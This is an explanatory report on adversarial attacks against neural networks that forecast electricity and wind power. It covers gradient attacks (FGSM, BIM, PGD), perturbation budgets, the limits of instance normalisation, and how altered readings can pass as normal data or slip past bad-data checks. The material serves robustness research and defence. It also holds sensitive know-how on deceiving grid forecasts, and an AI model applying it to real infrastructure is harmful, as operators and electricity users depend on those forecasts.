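# Adversarial attacks on load forecasting models that resemble normal data

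## How a load forecast is made, and three ways its input can change

Load forecasting estimates future demand on a system, usually the electricity consumption of a city or region over the coming hours and days. "Load" can also mean network traffic or computing demand, which the same methods can forecast. Many current forecasting models are deep neural networks. Like the networks that classify images, they are vulnerable to small changes in their input. Someone who chooses these changes with the model in mind can make the output badly wrong while the input still looks ordinary. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and making one is an adversarial attack.

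Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment and power stations take time to start, so grid operators must make decisions before they know what demand will be. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) lists four kinds of decision that depend on the forecast: which power stations to start (unit commitment), how much spare capacity to hold, how much each running station should produce (economic dispatch), and when to do maintenance. According to Today in Energy, a bulletin of the US Energy Information Administration, the bodies that balance supply and demand in each area use the day-ahead forecast to schedule power plants, then have generators adjust as actual demand differs from the forecast.

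PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, uses its short-term forecast to dispatch generation, commit units a day ahead and decide whether a generator or a line may go out of service (PJM, 2023). Its day-ahead market runs on the demand that buyers bid, so a forecast error would not enter that market directly. According to PJM's *Load Forecasting*, its forecasters aim to stay within 3 percent of actual use for the coming week. PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, an undated article with an example from July 2016, describes eight forecasting models, many of them neural networks, including the basic one for average days.

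### The sliding window

Most research on attacks concerns models that forecast from a fixed number of recent readings, called the input window. The horizon is the number of future steps in one forecast. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) set both to 96 steps, which they describe as standard in the field. With hourly data, the model uses four days of readings to forecast the next four days.

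Suppose the model's first forecast uses the readings from hours 1 to 96 to estimate the load in hours 97 to 192. An hour later, the model uses hours 2 to 97 to estimate hours 98 to 193. A year of 8,760 hourly readings yields 8,760 − 96 − 96 + 1 = 8,569 such pairs of input and outcome.

The reading for hour 96 is the newest value in the first window. It moves back one place with each new forecast until it is the oldest value in window 96, so one false reading can affect up to 96 successive forecasts. The false value must stay the same in all of those windows, because once it has been read it is part of the record. This requirement is called temporal consistency. Su and colleagues point out that many attack methods ignore it. These methods compute the best perturbation for each window separately, so they may give hour 96 a different false value in every window that contains it, even though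 a single stored series can hold only one value for that hour.

Past load is often only part of the input. The models that Chen and colleagues attacked also used temperatures, weather indicators and the calendar. The attack altered only the temperatures, because operators mostly get those from outside services. In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, Xu and Teng (2023) used a model that takes no past load, only 12 numbers that encode the weather and the time. They treated the time as safe from attack because an operator can check a date.

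### Measuring the error

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between forecast and actual load over the hours of the horizon. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared gap, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, which converts the figure back to megawatts. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. A four-hour forecast that misses by 100 MW every hour has an MAE and an RMSE of 100 MW. One that is exact for three hours and misses the fourth by 400 MW has the same MAE but an RMSE of 200 MW. An attack that causes a large error in a single hour can therefore look much worse by RMSE than by MAE.

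Research papers seldom report errors in megawatts, because they usually rescale each series by its mean and standard deviation first. An MSE of 1 then corresponds to an RMSE of one standard deviation. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports an MSE of 0.438 for a simple linear model on hourly readings from an electricity transformer, again with 96 readings in and 96 forecasts out. The square root is 0.66, so the RMSE on unaltered data was about two thirds of a standard deviation. This is called the clean error, and it is the baseline for any claim of damage.

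Su and colleagues measure damage as the percentage increase in error, and Windmann and colleagues measure it as the ratio of the new error to the clean one. Both measures are sensible, but they make a less accurate model look more robust. If an attack raises one model's MSE from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 0.40 to 0.50, both errors grow by 0.10, but the better model's error has doubled while the worse model's has grown by a quarter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, warn of this effect in their own relative measure and plot the absolute error beside it.

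An attacker does not know the true future load when the model makes its forecast, so Zhang and colleagues build their attacks against the model's own undisturbed forecast instead. Xu and Teng also use the undisturbed forecast to score their attacks, which measures how far the forecast moved but not whether it became less accurate.

### What an attacker may change, know and want

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change the input. Su and colleagues allow each reading to change by at most 10 percent of its own value, so a night reading of 600 MW may move by 60 MW and an evening reading of 1,000 MW by 100 MW. Zhang and colleagues think a time series needs more than one limit, so they cap both the share of readings that change and the size of each change, which they scale to the variance of the window. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit of 0.25 on the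 rescaled series, which is 50 MW at any hour if the load has a standard deviation of 200 MW. Because the limits are defined differently, their values are hard to compare directly across papers. Xu and Teng also study an attacker who only blocks some of the inputs, which the operator then replaces with zeros or averages. The budget in that case is the number of missing inputs.

How much the attacker knows is separate from how much the attacker can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full design and parameters, and can calculate how the forecast responds to a small change in each reading. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these and has to estimate the response, either by querying the model or by training a substitute and hoping that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the real model. The term "black-box" covers attackers with very different amounts of knowledge.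 The attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiments knows which family of network the operator uses, and has either a substitute set of historical data or a limited number of queries. Su and colleagues craft perturbations on one of four models and apply them to the other three. All four models are for the same dataset, which somewhat favors the attacker.

An untargeted attack aims to make the forecast as wrong as possible. A targeted attack aims to bring it close to a particular false forecast that the attacker has picked. Zhang and colleagues write the two as one problem:

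δ* = argmax over allowed δ of σ · L(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is the input window, δ the perturbation, f the model and L an error measure such as MSE. With σ = +1, y is the model's undisturbed forecast and the attacker drives the output away from it. With σ = −1, y is the attacker's chosen target and the attacker pulls the output towards it. Their targets are transformed copies of the undisturbed forecast: scaled up or down, turned upside down, tilted by a growing drift, or shifted in selected hours only. Chen and colleagues use a looser aim, in which the attacker pushes the forecast either up or down as far as the budget allows.

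An attack on a load forecast has no natural line between success and failure. An image classifier either names the right animal or does not, so an attacker needs only the smallest change that makes it name the wrong one. A forecast always has some error, as Feng and colleagues stress, and an attack increases it. Su and colleagues define success using two thresholds. The forecast's error on clean data must stay within the first, and its error under attack must exceed the second, which is at least as high. In their experiments, though, they maximise the error and report how large it became.

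All of these attacks happen when someone requests a forecast from a finished model. An attacker can also corrupt the data from which the model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "evasion" for changes to a deployed model's input and "poisoning" for interference with training. Backdoor attacks need control of both training and input, since the attacker plants a response during training and later triggers it with a pattern in the input. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) demonstrates backdoors in forecasting models that distort the forecast at chosen time steps and leave the rest accurate. Poisoning and backdoors call for different defences, mostly in the handling of training data, so from here on this report covers only the deployed model and its input.

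### Three cases

A deployed model can receive unusual readings for quite different reasons. Suppose that the load would otherwise have stayed near 1,000 MW.

| Case | Readings in the window | Future load | What a good forecaster should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real level shift | Rise by 100 MW | Rises by 100 MW | Follow the change |
| False offset | Rise by 100 MW | Stays where it was | Ignore the change |
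| Adversarial perturbation | Change in a shape chosen against the model | Stays where it was | Ignore the change |

A large new factory would produce a real level shift, and the right forecast would be 1,100 MW. A meter that has lost its calibration would produce a false offset, so the right forecast would still be 1,000 MW. The right forecast would also be 1,000 MW under an adversarial perturbation, which might raise the readings in some hours and lower them in others, with an average change of nearly zero.

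For example, a forecaster that simply repeats the previous day follows a real level shift within a day, but it follows a false offset just as quickly. Both can put the same 96 numbers in the window, so the window alone may not be enough to distinguish them. A forecaster that returns the long-run average for each hour is unaffected by any offset or perturbation in recent readings, but it will not account for the factory until someone recalculates the average. A test that contains only one row of the table would give one of these two forecasters a perfect score.

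Windmann and colleagues drew much the same boundaries in their benchmark. It corrupts the input history with sensor faults but leaves the future values unchanged, so the right response is always to ignore the fault. One of its eight faults is a constant offset of up to 0.75 standard deviations, which they call "drift", though other authors use that word for an error that grows with time. The benchmark leaves out real changes in the underlying process where scoring them would require a simulator to generate the future values. It also leaves out adversarial attacks because, unlike sensor faults, they depend on the model under test. A good score is therefore evidence of how a model handles faulty sensors, but little evidence of how it handles the cases in the top and bottom rows of the table.

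A false offset and an adversarial perturbation arise differently but can be the same size. For example, a 100 MW offset on a 1,000 MW load is within a 10 percent limit on perturbations. If an attacker calculated that a flat offset would do the most damage within that limit and injected it, the change would be both a false offset and an adversarial perturbation. The most damaging change usually has a different shape, so how a model handles ordinary offsets is a poor guide to how it handles an attack.

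### What "resembles normal data" can mean

Papers on these attacks generally claim that the altered series could pass for a normal one, but they do not all mean the same thing by this. NIST defines an adversarial example as similar to the original by "certain distance metrics", without specifying which ones. The choice matters a good deal for a load series, because a window of 96 readings has far fewer values in which a change could go unnoticed than an image with thousands of pixels.

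Most often, "resembling normal data" means that each reading changes only slightly, as in the 10 percent budget. This definition doesn't restrict how changes to neighbouring readings fit together. If an attacker adds 20 MW to a 1,000 MW load in every odd hour and subtracts 20 MW in every even hour, no reading changes by more than 2 percent, but the series now has a sawtooth pattern that ordinary demand lacks.

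Other researchers require the altered window to have a similar overall shape to the original. An earlier attack by Shen and Li, as Su and colleagues describe it, compares the two windows by cosine similarity, which treats each window as an arrow in 96-dimensional space and measures the angle between them. This detects changes in pattern but not in scale. Multiplying every reading by 1.5 leaves the angle at zero, although no operator would mistake the result for a normal day.

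Another way to judge whether an altered window resembles the original is to compare their frequency content. Any window is a sum of regular waves, and in a load series the slow ones, such as the daily cycle, are by far the strongest. Feng and colleagues argue that random, jagged noise reveals an attack because it disrupts this smoothness and regularity, and their method penalises any difference between the spectra of the altered and original windows. The sawtooth would fail this test. But windows with similar spectra can still differ greatly at individual readings. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), which studies classifiers rather than forecasters, notes that small edits to a few frequencies can produce large spikes in the reconstructed series, so its attack has to cap the change per reading separately.

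Temporal consistency is a condition on the whole record rather than on one window. Each of 96 altered windows may look normal on its own, but anyone who compares them will see at once that they contain different values for hour 96.

Last, resemblance can mean that no detector raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues limit the number of altered entries, the average change or the largest change, using each limit as a stand-in for a different kind of bad-data check. These limits are convenient, but they rely on information that a detector lacks. Computing a distance requires the original series, which the operator under attack does not have. The operator can only check whether the readings that arrived look like load in general. A perturbation well within its limit may fail that check, and a much larger one may pass if the altered readings look like load on a warm afternoon.

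## Mathematical analysis of level shifts and worst-case perturbations

A forecaster with three inputs is enough to show how a model can follow a change of level exactly and still overreact to a change of shape. Suppose it estimates the next hour's load from the last three hourly readings:

forecast = 1.5 × latest reading − 0.9 × the reading before + 0.4 × the reading before that

The weights 1.5, −0.9 and 0.4 sum to 1, so if all three readings are 1,000 MW, the forecast is 1,500 − 900 + 400 = 1,000 MW. Adding 100 MW to every reading adds 150 − 90 + 40 = 100 MW to the forecast. This increase is correct if the load has really shifted, but if the offset is false, the forecast is 100 MW too high.

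If the latest reading instead changes by +100 MW, the one before by −100 MW and the oldest by +100 MW, the forecast rises by 150 + 90 + 40 = 280 MW. No reading moves further than in the level shift, but each change now has the same sign as its weight, so the effects add up instead of partly cancelling. This is the largest rise possible with a budget of 100 MW per reading.

The same forecast can also be written in terms of hourly changes:

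forecast = latest reading + 0.5 × latest change − 0.4 × the change before it

A level shift across the whole window does not alter either hourly change. The zigzag turns them into +200 MW and −200 MW, which adds 100 + 80 = 180 MW to the 100 MW from the latest reading. Using recent changes to predict the next one helps the model when those changes are real, but also makes it vulnerable to false ones.

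Splitting the zigzag into a change of mean and a change of shape shows how little of the damage comes from the mean:

| Part of the change | Latest reading (MW) | One before (MW) | Two before (MW) | Effect on forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +33.3 | +33.3 | +33.3 | +33.3 |
| Shape | +66.7 | −133.3 | +66.7 | +246.7 |
| Total | +100 | −100 | +100 | +280 |

An attacker could raise the forecast without changing the window's mean. For example, changes of +100, −100 and 0 MW would raise the forecast by 240 MW.

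### Subtracting the mean and adding it back

Subtracting the window's mean before forecasting and adding it back afterwards does not protect this model, because the forecast stays the same. The weights sum to 1, so subtracting the mean from every reading lowers the forecast by exactly the mean, and adding it back restores the original value. After the zigzag, for example, the readings are 1,100, 900 and 1,100 MW, with a mean of 1,033.3 MW. The weighted sum of their deviations from the mean is 246.7 MW, and adding the mean gives 1,280 MW, the same forecast as without this step.

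Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, prove the general version. A linear forecaster has one row of weights for each hour of the horizon. If it subtracts the mean from its input and adds it back to the forecast, every row sums to 1, and any set of rows that each sum to 1 describes a forecaster of this kind. Using the latest reading instead of the mean leads to the same condition.

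Their proof also shows that when a model's weights do not sum to 1, the procedure divides the shortfall equally among them. Weights of 1.5, −0.9 and 0.3, for example, sum to 0.9, so a 100 MW level shift raises the forecast by only 90 MW. Adding 0.033 to each weight raises this response to the correct 100 MW. It hardly changes the pattern of weights that an attacker exploits, and the response to the zigzag only goes from 270 to 273 MW. In a window of 96 readings, the same correction would add only about 0.001 to each weight.

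### What instance normalisation guarantees

Instance normalisation also divides by the window's spread. Kim et al. (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift*, introduced the widely used version called RevIN. Some forecasters have the same step built in, including PatchTST, a transformer model that Windmann and colleagues tested. Without RevIN's optional learned scale and offset, the forecast is

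f(x) = s · g((x − m) / s) + m

where x is the input window, m its mean, s its standard deviation and g any neural network.

If every reading rises by 100 MW, m rises by 100 MW and s stays the same. The network g then receives the same numbers and returns the same output, and restoring the mean adds 100 MW to every hour of the forecast. This property, called shift equivariance, holds for any g and any offset. Likewise, multiplying every reading by a positive number multiplies the forecast by that number. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, prove the converse, that every function with both properties has the form above. They assume that the input and output are the same size, as in image denoising, but the argument also works when the input window and forecast horizon differ in length.

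The guarantee holds only when every reading in the window has shifted by the same amount. Until then, the shift changes the shape of the window as well as its mean. In the worked example, the forecast rises by 150 MW when only the latest reading has shifted, by 60 MW an hour later when two have shifted, and by the correct 100 MW when all three have. With a 96-hour window, the guarantee does not apply until four days after the shift begins.

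Even then, the guaranteed response may be wrong. A false offset passes in full into the forecast, and g cannot react to an implausible level because the normalisation has removed the level from its input. Not every real shift carries over unchanged into the future, either. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a signal that saturates. Two windows can look identical after normalisation but need different forecasts, because one is close to the ceiling and the other has room to rise.

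Instance normalisation barely constrains how a model responds to changes in a window's shape. Close to any one window, a smooth nonlinear model behaves almost like a linear one, with a local weight for each reading. Saied and Fleuret show that shift equivariance makes the local weights for each output sum to 1, but the weights can still be very large (150, −90 and −59 sum to 1). The scaling property fixes the response to one other change, stretching the window around its mean. In a window of 96 readings, this leaves 94 independent patterns of change for which normalisation does not constrain the response. The local weights also vary between windows, so a model that barely responds to a zigzag on one day may respond strongly to it on another.

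An attacker can also exploit the scaling property. Suppose that the load is 1,100 MW for twelve hours of each day and 900 MW for the other twelve, so its standard deviation is 100 MW. Raising the high readings to 1,210 MW and lowering the low ones to 810 MW changes each by 10 percent, which is within the budget that Su and colleagues use. The standard deviation doubles to 200 MW, but the normalised window does not change. Any forecaster with instance normalisation must therefore double the daily swing in its forecast. If the original forecast was right, the new one is 110 MW too high by day and 90 MW too low at night. This attack does not amplify the false change, but the altered series looks like an ordinary load with a stronger daily cycle.

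Extreme readings cause a different problem, because the mean and standard deviation are sensitive to outliers. Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, blame this sensitivity for a severe failure of RevIN on an electricity dataset. For example, in a 96-hour window with a standard deviation of 100 MW, a single false reading 1,000 MW above the mean raises the standard deviation to about 142 MW. The network then receives a flattened version of the other 95 readings, and denormalisation stretches its output by 42 percent. A spike that large would exceed most perturbation budgets. In nearly flat windows, dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies tiny changes. Berthelier and colleagues removed constant windows from their data because these windows made the normalised values explode.

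### The worst change of a given size

The 280 MW zigzag is the worst case when the budget caps each reading separately. A common alternative caps the Euclidean size of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a one-hour linear forecast, the worst change of size 1 is proportional to the weights, and its effect equals the Euclidean size of the weights. In the worked example, changes of about +0.84, −0.50 and +0.22 to the readings shift the forecast by √(1.5² + 0.9² + 0.4²) = 1.79. This is about three times the effect of a constant change of size 1, which adds 0.58 to each reading and so 0.58 to the forecast.

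The gap depends on the model's weights, as a comparison with two simpler forecasters shows. All three follow a full level shift exactly:

| Forecaster | Effect of +100 MW on every reading | Effect of +100, −100, +100 MW | Worst effect of a unit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three readings | 100 MW | 33 MW | 0.58 |
| Latest reading only | 100 MW | 100 MW | 1.00 |
| Worked example | 100 MW | 280 MW | 1.79 |

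A test using only constant offsets would rate them equally good. The average has the lowest possible worst-case effect for three weights that sum to 1, but it lags behind real rises and falls in demand. A longer window can make constant offsets look even more harmless. If the worked example received 96 readings and ignored the oldest 93, its worst unit change would still have an effect of 1.79, while a constant unit change would have an effect of only 0.10.

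Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, extend this calculation to forecasts of many hours. They write the linear model as a matrix H, with one row for each hour of the horizon and one column for each reading. The largest singular value of H is the worst error that a change of size 1 can cause, measured by the error's Euclidean size over the whole horizon. The corresponding right singular vector is the change that causes this error. For a single row, the largest singular value equals the 1.79 above. If the worked example forecasts three hours by feeding its own forecasts back in, the value becomes 2.84, compared with 1.00 for a constant change.

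Anand and Pappas apply the result to Spacetime, a forecaster built from state-space layers. Each such layer keeps an internal state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix at every time step. An encoder processes the readings and passes its output to a decoder, which then produces the forecast while feeding its own predictions back in. For a window of ℓ readings, the effect of reading j on forecast hour i, with both counted from zero, is

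H(i, j) = C̄ (Ā + B̄K̄)^i · Σ Ā^(ℓ−1−k) B̄ C A^(k−j) B, summed over k from j to ℓ − 1

Here, during the window, A updates the encoder's state and Ā updates the decoder's state, while Ā + B̄K̄ updates the decoder's state during the forecast. The other matrices carry values into and out of the states. The exponents on A and Ā increase with the length of the window, and those on Ā + B̄K̄ increase with the horizon.

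These powers grow or shrink depending on the spectral radius, the size of a matrix's largest eigenvalue. Over 96 steps, an eigenvalue of 1.05 multiplies its part of a disturbance by about 108, while an eigenvalue of 0.95 reduces its part to less than 1 percent of the original. Anand and Pappas conclude that the worst error can grow exponentially with the length of the window if A or Ā has a spectral radius above 1, and exponentially with the horizon if Ā + B̄K̄ does.

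If a linear forecaster follows level shifts because its weights sum to 1, and it uses its own forecasts as inputs, a constant load level continues forever in its forecasts, so one eigenvalue is exactly 1. The effects of some disturbances therefore never fade. In the worked example, the zigzag raises the forecasts for the next three hours by 280, 290 and 223 MW, and the error eventually settles near 211 MW.

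The exact result requires one encoder layer, one decoder layer, and identity functions in place of the feed-forward networks, which makes the model linear. The full Spacetime model has nonlinear activation functions, so a matrix like H describes it only for small changes around a particular window. The result also assumes a limit on the size of the change, whereas most of the paper's experiments limit the attacker by a detector's alarm threshold.

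Anand and Pappas checked the predictions on a noisy sine wave. They trained and attacked a separate linear predictor for each window length and each horizon, and found that the error rose steadily with both. This agrees with the theory, but the spectral radii they report make instability a doubtful explanation. When they varied the horizon, the radius of Ā + B̄K̄ stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, too close to 1 for much exponential growth. A longer horizon also adds hours to the total error, which raises it even in a stable model. When they varied the window length, the radius of A stayed between 0.87 and 0.93, so the encoder was stable. They don't report the radius of Ā, which could also have caused the error to grow with window length. Another bound allows the error to increase with the dimension of the decoder's state, but the measured error barely changed, at 4.04, 4.10 and 4.11 for dimensions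 2, 3 and 6.

### Why the window alone is not enough

Better weights can make the model less sensitive to a zigzag perturbation, but they cannot enable it to distinguish a real level shift from a false offset, because the two can produce identical input.

In the earlier example, the right forecast was 1,100 MW for the new factory and 1,000 MW for the faulty meter. A model that receives the same window in both cases must return the same forecast F. Its errors, |F − 1,100| and |F − 1,000|, add up to at least 100 MW, so at least one of them is 50 MW or more. This holds for any model, regardless of its design, size or training. Adding randomness does not remove the limit, because the average errors would still add up to at least 100 MW.

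A model can only divide the error between real and false shifts. If nine in ten such windows come from real shifts, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 1,090 MW. It is off by 10 MW when the shift is real and by 90 MW when it is false, for an RMSE of 30 MW. A model with instance normalisation cannot produce this compromise, because if it forecasts 1,000 MW from the original window, it must forecast 1,100 MW from the shifted one.

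A longer window helps only if real and false steps look different when they begin. Otherwise the older readings show when the step occurred but not what caused it. A similar ambiguity occurs in ordinary data. Berthelier and colleagues show windows from one electricity customer that are similar but were followed by different loads.

The limit applies to an adversarial perturbation only if real demand could have produced the altered window. The stronger daily cycle described above qualifies, since hot weather might produce the same readings. But a model could ignore a zigzag that never occurs in real demand, and doing so would not make it wrong on any real case. The 280 MW error is therefore a weakness of the particular model.

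In control theory, *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2015) derives a similar condition for detecting attacks on physical systems. A detector that never raises a false alarm cannot catch an attack if the same system, starting in a different state and not under attack, could have produced the same readings. Such a detector would miss a false offset of 100 MW if a load that started 100 MW higher would have produced the same readings.

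Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that an attacker can easily evade a monitor that checks each moment separately, but that evading one that uses the system's dynamics is much harder. The stricter monitor would probably detect a zigzag perturbation, but it can miss a constant offset, because the offset leaves every hourly change intact.

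The limit no longer applies if the model also receives information that differs between the two cases and that the attacker cannot alter. Chen, Kar and Moura prove this for trusted knowledge of the starting state, showing that an attack then stays hidden only if the alternative starting state that would explain the readings also agrees with that knowledge. For a load forecast, a second, independent meter could provide this information. It would read 1,100 MW if the factory had opened and 1,000 MW if only the first meter had drifted, so a model that received both readings could give the right forecast in each case. The measured output of power stations can also distinguish the two cases, since supply has to match demand. If the attacker can alter the second source as well, the model again cannot tell the cases apart.

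Other evidence that the attacker has not falsified, such as a record of a new factory connection or a forecast of hot weather, makes a real increase more likely but not certain. If such evidence raised the probability of a real shift from 90 to 99 percent, the best load forecast would move from 1,090 to 1,099 MW, and its RMSE would fall from 30 to about 10 MW.

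## Laboratory attacks that alter each input window separately

An attacker who knows the weights of a linear forecaster can use them to find the most damaging change to its input. In a deep network, the effect of changing a reading varies from window to window, so the attacker has to calculate it for each one. Training software already calculates how the error responds to each of the model's parameters. The same calculation can be applied to the input readings, and the result is a gradient that gives, for each reading, the effect of a small change on the error. Most laboratory attacks on forecasters follow this gradient, using algorithms that researchers first developed for image classifiers.

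### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every reading by the full budget ε in whichever direction increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the input window, f the model, L the error measure and y the true future load. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1.

Take the three-reading forecaster from the previous section and give it readings of 960, 1,000 and 1,040 MW, oldest first. It forecasts 1.5 × 1,040 − 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 960 = 1,044 MW. If the load turns out to be 1,030 MW, the error is 14 MW, and the gradient of the squared error is 2 × 14 times each weight. One step with a budget of 20 MW looks like this:

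| | Latest reading | One before | Two before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading (MW) | 1,040 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Gradient | +42.0 | −25.2 | +11.2 |
| Change (MW) | +20 | −20 | +20 |
| Altered reading (MW) | 1,060 | 980 | 980 |

The new forecast is 1,590 − 882 + 392 = 1,100 MW, so the error grows from 14 to 70 MW. The attacker changes the oldest reading as much as the others, even though it has the least influence, because each reading has its own limit and changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

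For a linear model, this single step finds the worst case. In a deep network the gradient changes as the readings move, so the best direction at the start may be wrong by the end of a large step. The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(t+1) = Clip( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x(t)), y)) )

Clipping moves any reading more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same algorithm but usually starts from a random point within that range. Researchers use the names loosely. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), for example, call their method PGD in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* but start from the unaltered window, because a random start made no significant difference in preliminary tests. A targeted attack replaces y with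 the target and the plus sign with a minus.

A random start matters if the attacker measures damage as the squared difference from the model's forecast on the unaltered input, as Zhang and colleagues do. Without one, this error and its gradient are both initially zero, so FGSM would not change any reading.

### Deciding when a forecast attack has succeeded

A forecast has no class boundary to cross, so an attack's success is a matter of degree. In the example above, each extra megawatt of budget adds 2.8 MW of error, so researchers have to choose how much error counts as success. If they used PJM's 3 percent aim, the threshold would be about 31 MW for a load of 1,030 MW. An attack with a budget of 5 MW per reading would then fail, with an error of 28 MW, and one with a budget just over 6 MW would succeed. With a threshold set, researchers can look for the smallest change that crosses it,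 as they do with images.

Heinrich and colleagues also define a semi-targeted attack, in which the attacker sets a lower and an upper bound for each hour and tries to do as much damage as possible while keeping the forecast between them. The attack succeeds if the forecast stays within the bounds. The bounds also help to hide the attack, since an unrestricted attack may produce a forecast so unrealistic that the operator discards it.

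Many experiments state no threshold and simply report how much the average error rose.

### Two studies of the same household

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, applied FGSM and BIM, two attacks from image classification, to forecasts that use several variables. They believed they were the first to study attacks on such forecasts, although Chen and colleagues had attacked load forecasts through their temperature inputs a year earlier. They used four years of readings of one household's power consumption, voltage, current and sub-meters, and trained three kinds of network to forecast its consumption from 14 hourly readings of seven variables. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the window. The others, an LSTM and a GRU, are recurrent networks, which read the window one step at a time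 and keep a running memory.

The budget was 0.2 on the normalised data. BIM took 200 steps of 0.001, just enough to reach that limit.

| Network | Rise in RMSE under FGSM | Rise in RMSE under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% |

Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages. BIM lowered the CNN's forecast for one hour from 2.10 to 0.37 kW and raised its forecast for another from 4.51 to 6.94 kW.

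Mode and Hoque also tested whether a perturbation made for one network would work on another. BIM perturbations made for the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 18.7 percent, compared with 22.9 percent for perturbations made for the LSTM itself. Those made for the GRU raised it by only 11.7 percent. An attacker with a substitute model can therefore cause much of the same increase in error, at least when both models were trained on the same data.

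Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked an LSTM on the same household's data, this time averaged by day. In the experiment they altered the inputs of the trained model, although their abstract describes the attack as poisoning the training process. At the smallest budget, 0.05, FGSM raised the RMSE by 54 percent and BIM by 68 percent. At the largest, 0.25, FGSM raised it by 390 percent and BIM by 499 percent.

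Krishan and colleagues report increases of 298 percent for FGSM and 394 percent for BIM against an LSTM at a budget of 0.2. These are roughly 20 times the increases of 12.3 and 22.9 percent that Mode and Hoque report for an LSTM on the same household at nominally the same budget. The two experiments differ in time step, window length and training, and neither study isolates which of these matters, so neither pair of figures should be quoted as the vulnerability of LSTMs in general.

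A change of 0.2 is not small in the later experiment either. Krishan and colleagues scaled each variable to lie between 0 and 1, so 0.2 is a fifth of the full range and more than two and a half times the model's RMSE of 0.076 on clean data. They judged from plots that the changes were almost imperceptible to the naked eye.

The importance of scale is even clearer in their second experiment, which attacked an LSTM that predicts hard disk failure from data scaled from 0 to 255. Budgets of 0.05 to 0.2 hardly affected its error. Krishan and colleagues attribute this to the model's inherent robustness, but 0.2 is less than a thousandth of the data's range. When they raised the budget to 11, about 4 percent of the range, FGSM increased the error by 317 percent.

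### Wind power, and a robustness score from 0 to 1

Heinrich and colleagues attacked two models that forecast wind power eight hours ahead. They altered only the wind speeds in the input, by at most about 0.5 m/s. According to the power curve of a common turbine, a change of that size should never alter the output by more than 10 percent of the turbine's rated power. This gives a natural threshold, because a forecast that moves much further has overreacted to the change in wind.

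One model was an LSTM that forecasts the output of a single wind farm from its past output and a wind speed forecast for each of the next eight hours. The other was a CNN that forecasts the output of all Germany from weather maps. Each map has 100 × 85 cells, and the model uses five of them for each hour it forecasts. The errors in this table are percentages of installed capacity:

| | LSTM, single farms | CNN, all Germany |
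|---|---|---|
| Wind speeds open to attack | 8 | 42,500 for each forecast hour |
| Clean RMSE | 12.90 | 5.24 |
| RMSE under random noise | 13.01 | 5.22 |
| RMSE under untargeted PGD | 15.30 | 46.18 |
| Score, semi-targeted attacks | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Score, targeted attacks | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Heinrich and colleagues limited the random noise to the same budget as PGD and kept the most damaging of 100 tries for each window. The noise barely changed either model's error, so the CNN's accuracy collapsed under PGD because of the perturbation's pattern, not its size. PGD moved the CNN's forecasts by roughly 40 percent of capacity, four times the most that the power curve could explain. The changes in the LSTM's forecasts stayed well within that limit.

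The scores in the last two rows combine two questions: how much less accurate the forecast became, and how close it came to what the attacker wanted. Heinrich and colleagues call the result the Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its two parts are

P = min(1, exp(1 − E_attack / E_clean))

D = min(1, exp(1 − d_clean / d_attack))

E is the RMSE between the forecast and the true values, and d is the RMSE between the forecast and the attacker's target. In a semi-targeted attack, d measures only how far the forecast lies outside the bounds. The total is the harmonic mean, 2PD / (P + D), unless the user weights one part more heavily.

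An attack with no effect scores 1. An attack that doubles the error gives P = exp(−1) = 0.37, and one that halves the distance to the target gives D = 0.37. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. If P is 0.9 and D is 0.1, for example, the total is 0.18. A model therefore cannot score high if its forecast has become useless, even if the forecast misses the attacker's target.

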